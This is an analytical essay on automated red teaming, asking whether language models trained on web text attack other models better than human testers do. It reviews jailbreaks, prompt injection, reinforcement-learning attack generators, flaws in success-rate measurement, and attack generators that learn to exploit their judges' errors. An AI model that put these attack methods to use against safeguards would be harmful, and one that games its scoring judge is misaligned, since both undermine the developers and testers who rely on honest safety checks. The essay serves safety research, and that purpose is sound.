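# Whether language models trained on internet text attack other models better than human red-teamers, and what that means for safety testing

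## How people and models red-team a language model

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before others do. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the US military had formal "red teams" by the 1960s, which stood in for the Soviet Union, and that computer security later adopted the name. A red team for a language model writes inputs meant to make the model reveal what its developer wants it to withhold, such as help with a crime, or act against the person it works for.

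The attackers may be people (human red-teamers, or testers for short) or other language models. One argument for using models is that their training text covers a large part of the web and so contains the tricks of millions of people. A model trained on that text might devise attacks that no single tester would think of. Whether it does depends a good deal on what counts as a success and which people it is compared with.

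### The system under attack

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, which takes weeks or months according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the model learns to predict text drawn largely from the web. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and developers adjust it towards the ones people prefer. Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly during post-training.

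Many products add protection around the model, such as a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against misuse, although they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. The term "target model" covers the model under attack and any safeguards around it, because the classifier may still block an attacker who gets past the model's refusals.

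A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Sometimes rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps is enough. A universal jailbreak is one pattern that works on many forbidden requests with little change, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. In a prompt injection, the attacker places hostile instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. That user may never see the instructions.

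During post-training, developers train the model on the attacks that testers find, a practice called adversarial training. It requires specific examples of failure, so developers can train only against weaknesses that someone has already found.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

Only one of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined ended with the release of a full set of attacks. For that exercise, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, two online marketplaces for paid tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

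Before each conversation, testers wrote a short note describing their plan of attack. Their instructions were to "make the AI behave badly", keeping to one topic at a time and avoiding obvious profanity, but they could otherwise choose their own approach. At every turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies gave testers two chances per turn to find a failure, and their choices provided data for training a model to score harmlessness. Most conversations lasted four turns or fewer. At the end, testers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

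The assistant was one of twelve models, assigned at random. There were four types of model, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training).

| Model type | How it worked | What happened as the model grew |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One sample conversation turned the model into a chat assistant | No clear trend |
| Prompted | Fourteen examples showed helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | No clear trend |
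| Rejection sampling | The model wrote 16 replies, and the tester saw only the two that the scoring model ranked least harmful | No clear trend, but the hardest type to attack, level with RLHF at the largest size |
| RLHF | Training pushed the model towards replies that the scoring model preferred | Harder to attack |

The campaign recorded 38,961 attacks. The trends in the table come from the automated harmlessness score, while the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size for any model type. The RLHF models were trained to do well on the same kind of automated score, which may partly explain their good results. Ganguli and colleagues observed that the rejection sampling models tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

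All twelve models are primitive by the standards of 2026, so their ranking is now of historical interest, but the record of how people behave as attackers is more useful today. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers wrote some 80% of the attacks. Some workers filled in a template repeatedly, since payment by the task rewards speed. Nobody tried to obtain harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff, attacking informally, found successful role-play attacks that do not appear in the released data.

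People also disagreed about how successful the attacks were. Three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks, and their ratings and the original tester's agreed only weakly. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49.

### The automated loop

In automated red teaming, an attack generator writes test cases, the target model replies, and a judge marks the failures. The generator is a language model or an agent built on one; the judge can be a classifier, another language model or a person. Perez and colleagues published early experiments of this kind in 2022. In some later systems, the generator revises its attack after each refusal, over many rounds. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write attacks for new goals stated in ordinary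 words.

Attack generators tend to produce similar attacks. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) reports high success rates in Turkish and English over twelve experiments, but also high similarity among the attacks, and a thousand variants of one trick may expose only one weakness. The requests used to test attackers can also be flawed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. They found that, of the ten about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven fell somewhere in between. An attacker can succeed easily on such a list because the target model may be allowed to answer some of the requests.

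The target's replies vary by chance, because a language model normally picks each word at random from a weighted list. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, with no jailbreak. In their main benchmark, none of the plain requests succeeded. They then drew 100 replies to each request, and a model acting as judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the replies were incoherent, so that figure may be too high, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

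Judges make the largest errors. The crudest ones search a reply for stock refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training text, this method reported success on 96.0% of the requests, while a model judge with stricter criteria reported success on 2.7%. For one target, most of the replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 1,040 replies from two models. The judges reported success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One classifier flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. For some goals, only a specialist can tell whether a reply is harmful, a limitation that *Training a General Purpose Automated Red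 Teaming Model* acknowledges for its own results.

A short formula from Chouldechova and colleagues shows how such errors enter the result. Let α be the true share of replies that are failures, t the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. On average the reported rate is then

tα + f(1 − α).

Suppose a target model fails 2% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of those failures but wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. The reported failure rate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. False alarms make up a larger share of the flagged replies as real failures become rarer, which is a problem when testing a well-defended model.

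### What to count

Attack success rate has two common definitions. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) defines it per attempt, as the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. The other definition is per goal: the share of goals, such as "obtain instructions for this crime", for which at least one attempt succeeded.

The two can lie far apart. Suppose that an attack works on 1% of tries. The chance that it fails 100 independent tries in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is 63%. In general, with a chance p per try and K tries, the chance of at least one success is

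1 − (1 − p)^K.

With 392 tries, a number that Chouldechova and colleagues take from a published experiment, the same 1% becomes 98%.

This arithmetic assumes that the tries are independent and that p stays fixed, which may not hold if attackers adapt or goals differ in difficulty. For example, if an attacker makes 100 tries at each of 100 goals and every goal has a 1% chance of success per try, the success rate is 1% per attempt and about 63% per goal. If one goal succeeds on every try and the other 99 never do, the rate per attempt is still 1%, but the rate per goal is also 1%. More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, 100 tries against a model that never fails will produce at least one "success" 99% of the time. Partly for these reasons, researchers dispute whether published success rates can be compared at all.

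The query budget is the number of messages that an attacker may send to the target model, and a success rate per goal is hard to interpret without it. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each one would succeed just under 7% of the time.

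A mild insult counts the same as a workable weapon design in a success rate, so severity has to be measured separately. StrongREJECT, a published scoring scheme, gives a refusal zero and rates any other reply by how specific and convincing it is. The score reflects how usable an answer looks, but not whether it would work. Diversity is how much the attacks differ from one another, and *PersonaTeaming* reports a score for it alongside the success rate. Severity and diversity should be reported more often. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported a success rate, 21 a harm score and 11 the diversity of the attacks.

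Red-teaming by people also takes time and money. The Mechanical Turk workers in 2022 could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so the whole campaign took at most about 3,900 hours of attacking. Their pay came to at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. An automated attacker saves most of the typing, but someone still has to build it, pay for its computing and check what it finds.

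### Which humans?

A claim that models attack "better than humans" can use any of four standards for human performance, and the average tester is the lowest. In the 2022 campaign, testers rated their own attacks successful about 35% of the time, against models with far weaker safeguards than current ones. A generator that outperforms the average tester can take over routine work, but this doesn't show that its attacks are especially devious.

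Ganguli and colleagues estimated how effective each worker was and found that some were much better than others. But the top scorer among 300 people owes part of the lead to luck. A fair comparison between a model and the best human tester would therefore choose the tester first and then set new goals for both.

A team of experts can combine knowledge that no single member has. Feffer and colleagues found that companies hand-picked specialists in fields such as national security, healthcare and law, and gave them looser time limits than crowdworkers. Some specialists received versions of the model without its safeguards. Crowdworkers under time pressure chose risks where they could succeed easily, and could leave more complex ones untested. Experts can also tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous, so a model that generates attacks may succeed more often than they do and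 still find fewer important failures.

The strongest group of attackers is everyone online taken together. A model faces this group once it is public, and even a large contest samples only part of it. Bengio and colleagues cite one initiative that crowdsourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The public has an advantage through its size alone. If one person in a thousand would find a certain trick, a team of ten has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of ten thousand users almost certainly includes one.

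### Testing with days to spare

Developers and outside testers often have to choose quickly between these kinds of attacker. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute spent eight days testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026.

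To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 conversations. At ten an hour, that would take twelve or thirteen people three full working days, while an attack generator can do it unattended. If generators only match the average tester, a developer should use them to run many attacks and have experts keep inventing new ones. If generators match a team of experts, the experts can spend those days working out which failures are dangerous, and engineers can start on repairs before the release date.

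## The argument that internet text makes a better attacker

Testers have to guess what the public will try once a system is released. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and took it down within 16 hours, after several users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the one these users chose. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) give Tay as an example of what manual testing misses. They argue that the cost of human testers limits both the number and variety of attacks.

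A language model's training text includes the writing of people like Tay's users. That suggests an argument for models as attackers:

1. The web records the tactics of very many people, used on other people and, more recently, on language models.
2. Pretraining absorbs many of these tactics.
3. An attack generator can sample the tactics and combine them, thousands of times over.
4. One human tester knows only a few of them.
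5. The generator will therefore find attacks that the tester would miss.

This numbered version reconstructs the argument from claims that researchers have published separately. An article from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, contains several of them, including that models learn from billions of public websites and that human testers often fail to write a wide enough variety of prompts. But the article mentions the websites to explain why chatbots can produce harmful text, and it doesn't infer that training on the same text makes a model a good attacker.

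*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) offers the closest general version of this argument, though it is not about red teaming. It examines when a model trained to imitate many people can outperform each of them. One way is to learn from specialists in different subjects and apply the right specialist's knowledge to each question, which lets the model handle more subjects than any one of them. This works only if the sources differ enough. Attackers on the web probably do, since a con artist and a programmer know different tricks. It is less clear how often, and how well, a model generating attacks would use the rarer tricks.

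### How many tactics a generator would cover

Suppose that N tactics exist and that each attack uses one of them, picked at random with equal chances. By the formula for repeated tries, with a chance of 1/N per try, the expected share of tactics that appear at least once in n attacks is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^n.

With 1,000 tactics and 3,000 attacks, the generator covers 95% of the tactics. A tester who knows 20 of them covers 2%, however many attacks they write. On these assumptions the generator easily beats a single tester, but a crowd could match it. If each person knew 20 tactics picked at random, 150 people would together cover 95%, and Anthropic recruited more than twice that many in 2022. A real crowd would cover less, because people tend to know the same popular tactics.

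A real generator would also cover fewer tactics, since it won't pick them all equally often. If the most common of 1,000 tactics is twice as likely as the second most common, three times as likely as the third, and so on, the same 3,000 attacks cover about 61% of them. A tactic with a probability of one in a million has only a 0.3% chance of appearing at all. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million attacks, and a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies would raise some 150,000 false alarms. The argument therefore works best for tactics that a single tester is unlikely to know but that a generator writes fairly often.

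Combining tactics in pairs gives 499,500 possible pairs from 1,000 tactics, and 190 from the tester's 20. The extra pairs may be useful, since *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports that combined attacks succeeded more often than single ones. But if each attack uses one pair, 3,000 attacks can cover at most 0.6% of the 499,500.

Attacks that look different may also share a tactic. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a trained attacker whose extra variety was in how it framed its attacks, with no new strategies. In such a case, 3,000 attacks count as far fewer than 3,000 draws in the formula.

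### Common tactics and rare ones

Most of what people write isn't cunning, and a model that imitates its training text will mostly produce common tactics, which developers have had the most time to defend against. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes a similar weakness in automated attackers, which often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

The usual ways of sampling text from a model can make rare tactics even rarer. Perez and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which limited each word choice to the most likely candidates that together held 95% of the probability. If every wording of a tactic needs a word outside that group, the generator will never write it, no matter how many attacks it produces.

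An experiment with chess shows how a model can outperform the people it imitates, and why this may not help an attacker. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They trace the improvement to sampling at a low temperature, a setting that makes likely choices even more likely. If players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of ten mistakes, each 6% of the time, a faithful imitator does the same. At a temperature of 0.25, the sampler raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales the results, so the best move comes up 99.5% of the time. In an attack generator, the same setting would favour whatever most people would try, and rare tricks would almost disappear along with the mistakes.

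The best reply is that a prompt can shift the generator away from typical web text. Perez and colleagues found that simple one-sentence prompts were enough to get the kinds of test they wanted, including inputs that rarely occur in ordinary text. If a request for manipulative messages raises a tactic's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, a batch of 3,000 attacks has a 95% chance of including it. Researchers can also give the generator extra reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording or meaning, as the team in MIT CSAIL's article did.

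These methods answer much of the objection, but they help less with tactics the researchers haven't thought of. The researchers can't ask for such a tactic by name, and attacks can score higher for variety without using any new strategy.

### Skill and refusals

A generator may also have a tactic in its training text and still use it badly. Many attacks take several turns, and the attacker has to judge each reply before choosing the next message. Assume that all 1,000 tactics would work if someone carried them out properly, that the generator picks them evenly, and that it carries out any one of them properly with probability q. The chance that 3,000 attacks include a successful use of a given tactic is then

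1 − (1 − q/1,000)^3,000.

If q is 10%, the generator succeeds with about 260 tactics, far more than a tester who knows 20 and never makes a mistake. If q is 1%, it succeeds with about 30. For a tactic that takes five steps, with a one in five chance of getting each step right, q falls to 0.03%. If all the tactics were like that, the generator would succeed with about one. Making many attempts can compensate for frequent mistakes in short attacks, but much less in long ones.

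Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the red-teaming company Gray Swan and a member of OpenAI's board, doubts that models become good attackers just by improving generally. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, he argues that attacks have to take the target model outside the range of its normal inputs, and most models don't learn to do that. He thinks a good attacker needs specialised training, with a lot of data from skilled human red-teamers. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI thinks people are still better than a search that makes small changes and keeps whatever helps at recognising a pattern that will work elsewhere. Such a search may only have found a lucky wording.

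Training can supply some of the missing skill. Gray Swan's founders say their trained attacker now breaks models better than people do, though Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive, limits the claim to a fixed time and set of tasks and doesn't call the attacker superhuman. They sell the system, so they have an interest in the claim. Even if they are right, the attacker's skill comes partly from the extra training and the people who supplied the data for it, which weakens the case for internet text as the main cause.

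Post-training creates a separate obstacle, because a commercial model will often refuse to write a jailbreak. Kolter calls the leading models "extremely bad at automated red teaming" for this reason, even where they may have the know-how. Anyone who can train the model can get around this. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* started from a model with safety training and still produced an effective attacker. Developers can also use versions trained only to be helpful, as *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) did in one test with an internal OpenAI model. Outside testers may have no such version. When a commercial model attacks badly, the cause may be its refusals, in which case its performance is weak evidence of what it learned in pretraining.

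### What the web leaves out

Skilled testers have good reasons not to post their best attacks. A bounty hunter may be able to sell an attack only while the developer doesn't know about it, and publishing it lets the developer fix the weakness. The tactics on the web are therefore probably older and weaker than the ones experts keep to themselves, and a model can't learn attacks from pretraining if nobody wrote them down.

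A generator might still find a secret tactic by combining public ones. It may also contain information that no tester has. Perez and colleagues used DeepMind's Gopher as both attacker and target, and expected this to make the attacker good at finding the target's problems. In one exchange, the attacker asked for the email address of a specific person or organisation, and the target had memorised it. A human expert can't easily match this knowledge, though it probably helps more with extracting private data than with getting past refusals.

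Another difficulty is that the generator's training text usually dates from before the target model's release, so it can't describe that model's particular weaknesses. The target's developer can also read the same forums and train against the tactics posted there.

However, different models share many weaknesses. Perez and colleagues point out that inputs that fool one model often fool others, and *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) reports that attack experience gathered on some models carried over to others. Wallace and colleagues also warn that models trained against small collections of known attacks overfit to the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Old tactics are therefore still useful starting points, but less so against new kinds of product. An agent that reads email and runs code can fail in ways that few people had discussed online before such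 agents existed.

### Testers with the web and a model

Premise 4 is the weakest because it assumes that testers work from memory. Real testers can search the same forums, and a team can keep a shared list of tactics. A tester with a list of all 1,000 tactics would no longer lack the knowledge, but would still be slower than the model. At ten conversations an hour, trying each tactic once would take 100 hours.

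Testers can also leave the repetitive work to a model. In *17*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Filan (2022) interviewed Daniel Ziegler, whose team at Redwood Research was training a classifier to catch any sentence that introduced an injury into a story. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, then rewrote examples in several ways, and people checked the versions that got past the classifier. Checking took much less time than writing, so the team got more attacks from the same hours of human work, though the ideas still came from people.

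A defender of the argument can answer that if testers get most of their attacks from a model, that is evidence that models are powerful. That is fair, but then the useful comparison is between a model alone and a person with a model. Perez and colleagues themselves presented their method as a complement to manual testing.

### Three sources of strength

If a generator does beat human testers, internet text may not be the reason. The generator might succeed because of breadth, meaning the number of tactics it can draw on from its training text. It might also succeed because of general abilities such as reasoning and planning, which help with almost any task, or because it searches harder, trying an attack, observing the target's response and revising the attack many times. The argument holds only if breadth accounts for much of the success.

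Search can work well without much knowledge of human tactics if it gets feedback. In the earlier example of an attack with five steps, the generator gets each step right one time in five. If it learns only whether the whole attack worked, it needs 3,125 complete attempts on average. If it can see which step failed and retry only that step, it needs an average of five tries per step, or 25 in all. Feedback also helps people. Ziegler's contractors saw the classifier's numerical score as well as its verdict, so they could tell whether a change had brought them closer to fooling it.

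Each source predicts something different about what would strengthen the generator and what would help people catch up.

| Source of strength | What should make the generator better | What should help people catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of knowledge | More attack material, with the same model and query budget | A good list of tactics |
| General ability | A more capable model, with the same attack material and query budget | More skilled testers |
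| Search with feedback | A larger query budget and more informative responses from the target | The same query budget and feedback as the generator |

Breadth and general ability can both help a generator on its first attempt, before it has seen any response from the target, but search on that target can't. If the generator's lead appears only after hundreds of attempts, search is the more likely explanation. Testing against a new kind of system helps to tell breadth from general ability. A generator that relies on remembered tactics should do worse if its training text never discusses that kind of system, while a capable one should be able to work out an approach.

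Larger models have often learned from more text and also reason better, so comparing a small model with a large one can't show which of the two matters for attacking. A cleaner experiment would keep the model the same and change only the attack material.

Dedicated training complicates matters further, because a model may break a new target on its first attempt thanks to search it did during training. In reinforcement learning, a generator makes many attempts, and training strengthens the behaviors that succeed. Wallace and colleagues compare a prompted model that gets one attempt, the same model with repeated access to the target, and GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained specifically to attack. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of search on the target, and comparing the last two shows what dedicated training adds. The design can't separate breadth from general ability, because it doesn't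 vary the models' training text.

Who benefits most from attack generators also depends on why they succeed. Perez and colleagues note that companies often limit how many messages outside users can send, while a developer's own red team is limited only by its computing power. If generators succeed mainly through search, a developer can find failures that outsiders with an equally good generator would take much longer to find. If they succeed through breadth, the developer has less of an advantage, because anyone with a model trained on similar text can try the same tactics from the first message.

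## The first experiments with pretrained attackers

In 2022 Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot that was also built from Gopher. This was one of the first experiments in automated red teaming, and it is the closest to a test of pretraining alone, because in its simplest version the attacker had only its pretraining and a one-line prompt. The chatbot was given a prompt that described it as respectful, polite and inclusive and included a sample conversation. It had no post-training, so the attacker didn't have to get past any trained refusals. The attack succeeded if the chatbot gave an offensive reply to a single opening question, which is a much easier goal than a modern jailbreak.

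### Four ways to write the questions

For zero-shot generation, the researchers gave Gopher the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. They collected 500,000 different questions, and the judge rated the chatbot's replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) as offensive. The heading didn't mention offence or provocation. The questions were mostly about work, school, family, romance and hobbies, so they tested the chatbot with small talk learned from the web more than with devious tactics.

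Few-shot generation added five of these questions to the prompt as examples, favouring the ones that had drawn bad replies. The chance of picking a question was proportional to

e^(r/T),

where r is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive, and T is a setting that the researchers fixed at 0.1 for the main experiment. A question with an r of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with an r of 0.1. The share of offensive replies rose to 7.7%.

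For supervised learning, the researchers trained Gopher on the zero-shot questions that had succeeded. They made only one pass through the data to keep the questions varied. This version reached 8.7%.

The researchers then trained the supervised version with reinforcement learning, using the judge's scores as the reward. A penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged the generator from settling on one successful question. With the weakest of the three penalties they tried, over 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The generator had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, which often drew an offensive answer.

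| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Overlap in wording (lower means more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
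| Paid people | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

The last column gives Self-BLEU, a measure of how closely each question's wording matches the most similar of 1,000 others from the same source.

Whenever Gopher's own questions became more difficult, meaning that they drew bad replies more often, they also became less diverse. This happened because a generator trained only to succeed is not rewarded for variety. If one question works 90% of the time and another 80%, always asking the first succeeds 90% of the time, while alternating between them succeeds 85% of the time. A developer may still want both questions, because they may expose different faults.

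All the methods used the same pretrained model, so the rise from 3.7% to 42.3% came from feedback on the target's replies. That points to search, rather than breadth of knowledge, among the three possible sources of strength. General ability didn't seem to matter much either. A version of Gopher with 7 billion parameters, a fortieth the size of the full model, got offensive replies to 4.3% of its zero-shot questions. But the task was easy, and a larger model might have an advantage against a target that refuses.

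The researchers also prompted the attacker for questions about phone numbers. Of the chatbot's 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. They searched the replies to the original half million questions for private or copyrighted text and found 1,709 in which the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. In longer conversations, where the researchers prompted the attacker to provoke the chatbot subtly, offensive replies became more common as the exchange went on.

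### The comparison with paid testers

The human questions came from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset, which Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) describe in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. They paid crowdworkers to talk naturally with chatbots while trying to elicit unsafe replies, and collected 5,784 conversations. Perez and colleagues put 2,598 opening questions from the dataset to the Gopher chatbot, which gave offensive replies to 11.7% of them.

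People were about three times as successful per question as the zero-shot generator, though their questions were slightly less varied. They beat the supervised version on both measures. The version trained by reinforcement learning with the strong penalty was slightly more successful than people and slightly more repetitive.

The smaller generator did better. With few-shot prompts strongly weighted towards past successes, it got offensive replies to 13.4% of its questions and had an overlap score of 33.7, so its questions were both more successful and more varied than the human set. The higher success rate may be due to chance, since a gap that large would appear about one time in sixteen if two sets of 2,598 questions were equally effective. The difference in variety is much clearer.

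Volume favours the generator even more. At 11.7%, the human questions produced about 300 failures, against more than 18,000 for the zero-shot run.

People and the generator also found different kinds of failure. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot ones. Roughly three-quarters of the failures that people found came from offensive questions, so they mostly showed that the chatbot would join in when a user was rude. About five-sixths of the zero-shot failures were rude replies to inoffensive questions, a problem more users would run into.

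The researchers also listed the 100 noun phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, and 37 of them didn't occur anywhere in BAD. This may not mean that the generator found failures people had missed, because the replies in BAD came from other chatbots, which may simply have used different phrases. The generator's questions provide stronger evidence. Of the 100 phrases in them that most often led to offensive replies, 35 were missing from what people wrote. Even so, half a million questions will contain many phrases that a few thousand conversations don't. To tell whether the generator tried a wider range of attacks than people did, one would also need to know how many of the successful human phrases it never produced.

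### An uneven contest

Perez and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' attacks on a chatbot the crowdworkers had never seen. The crowdworkers had attacked several versions of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, and, in fewer conversations, DialoGPT. The few-shot, supervised and reinforcement learning generators all benefited from half a million earlier questions to the actual target. Only the zero-shot generator had no such feedback, and it scored lower than the crowdworkers on difficulty. Its prompt hadn't asked for attacks, though, and one that did might have narrowed the gap.

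Using only the workers' opening questions also hid much of what they could do. Their conversations lasted 14 turns, and some began with a plain greeting. Xu and colleagues report that 29% of the standard BlenderBot's messages were offensive. That figure isn't directly comparable with 11.7%, because it comes from a different chatbot and from human labels, but it suggests that the workers drew many of the offensive replies after the opening.

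The human sample is described as 2,598 opening questions, but Xu and colleagues give the same number as the total for all messages, from people and chatbots together, in the test portion of BAD. The match may be a coincidence, or the description of the sample may be wrong. The examples that Perez and colleagues print do look like opening questions written by people.

The generator also had the advantage of sharing a base model with its target, which no human tester could match.

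The judge was a smaller version of Gopher that the researchers had trained on BAD, and this training may have favoured the human attackers. BAD contains offensive replies that people drew from BlenderBot, so the judge may miss new kinds that a generator draws from Gopher. It may also have learned to label a reply as offensive more readily when the question was offensive, which would raise the human score. Its training labels were uncertain too, because Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately about what was offensive (0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

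On BAD itself, the judge was right about 84.5% of the time. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 27, the measured failure rate would be 3.7%, the same as the zero-shot result, even if the chatbot never failed. The printed examples include plainly offensive replies, so the true rate wasn't zero, but it could be well below 3.7%.

Perez and colleagues found one of the judge's errors themselves. The judge initially rated the generator's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In BAD, people always spoke first and were offensive more often than the chatbots, so the judge had learned to associate odd-numbered turns with offensive language. The researchers corrected for this by putting a greeting before each question, which moved the question to an even-numbered turn.

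The experiment has biases that favor each side, so it can't show whether models or people are better attackers. It supports the researchers' more modest view that the method complements manual testing. A pretrained model with a trivial prompt found thousands of candidate failures, many in response to questions that a hostile tester might not bother to ask.

### Collapse onto a few attacks

The trade-off between difficulty and diversity also appeared with much smaller models. *No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) repeated the experiment using GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 770 million parameters, to attack BlenderBot. The zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time. After few-shot generation, further training on the results and then reinforcement learning, the rate reached 68.9%, but 83% of the generator's lines contained the same sexual word. Judged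 by success rate alone, the final generator would seem a far better attacker than the zero-shot version, although it had learned little more than one way to cause offence.

One remedy is to reward variety directly. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 Large to make a version of GPT-3 produce false statements. They rewarded it both for succeeding and for writing prompts that differed from the rest of the batch. When they removed the variety reward, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. In a separate experiment on toxic text, a generator trained without the variety reward mostly repeated two common words and got no toxic replies. With the reward, 31% of the target's outputs were toxic, compared with under 1% when the target wrote without a prompt. The variety reward therefore helped the generator find successful attacks as well as avoid repeating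 them.

A generator can vary its prompts within each training batch and still repeat them from one batch to the next. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, therefore rewarded prompts that differed from all earlier ones. If a successful prompt loses some of its novelty reward each time it appears, a less successful but new prompt eventually earns more reward. They also gave their generator, the smallest version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, a bonus for randomness.

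The curiosity method found many more distinct attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues generated 120,000 prompts against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and counted the distinct prompts whose replies the judge scored above 0.9 for toxicity. Four runs of ordinary reinforcement learning produced 11, 39, 69 and 8,395. The curiosity method produced about 50,000, though many of these may exploit the same weakness. Raising the sampling temperature, or strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, didn't match the curiosity method's combination of difficulty and variety.

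### Attackers that exploit the judge

A generator trained on a judge's scores learns to produce whatever raises those scores, including text the judge scores highly by mistake. Casper and colleagues showed this by training generators against three judges of false statements.

The researchers trained three judges. They preferred the one trained on 20,000 statements generated by GPT-3, which contractors had labelled as commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither. They trained another on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims, and the third on labels from ChatGPT.

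| Labels used to train the judge | Flagged as false before the attack | Flagged as false during the attack | What the target wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for GPT-3's statements | 30% | 74% | Fragments about US politics, some resembling misinformation |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text, mostly making no claim that could be true or false |
| ChatGPT's labels for GPT-3's statements | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or nonsense resembling computer code |

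The measured success rate was lowest with the judge trained on human labels and highest with CREAK's judge. CREAK has no category for text that makes no claim, so its judge had to label such text true or false, which the generator exploited. ChatGPT's labels included a "neither" category, but they matched the human labels for only 54% of the statements. Casper and colleagues concluded that human labels were essential. But their preferred judge recognised only 44% of the false statements in a validation set, and many of the political replies that the researchers print break off into gibberish, so it is hard to tell how many are really false claims.

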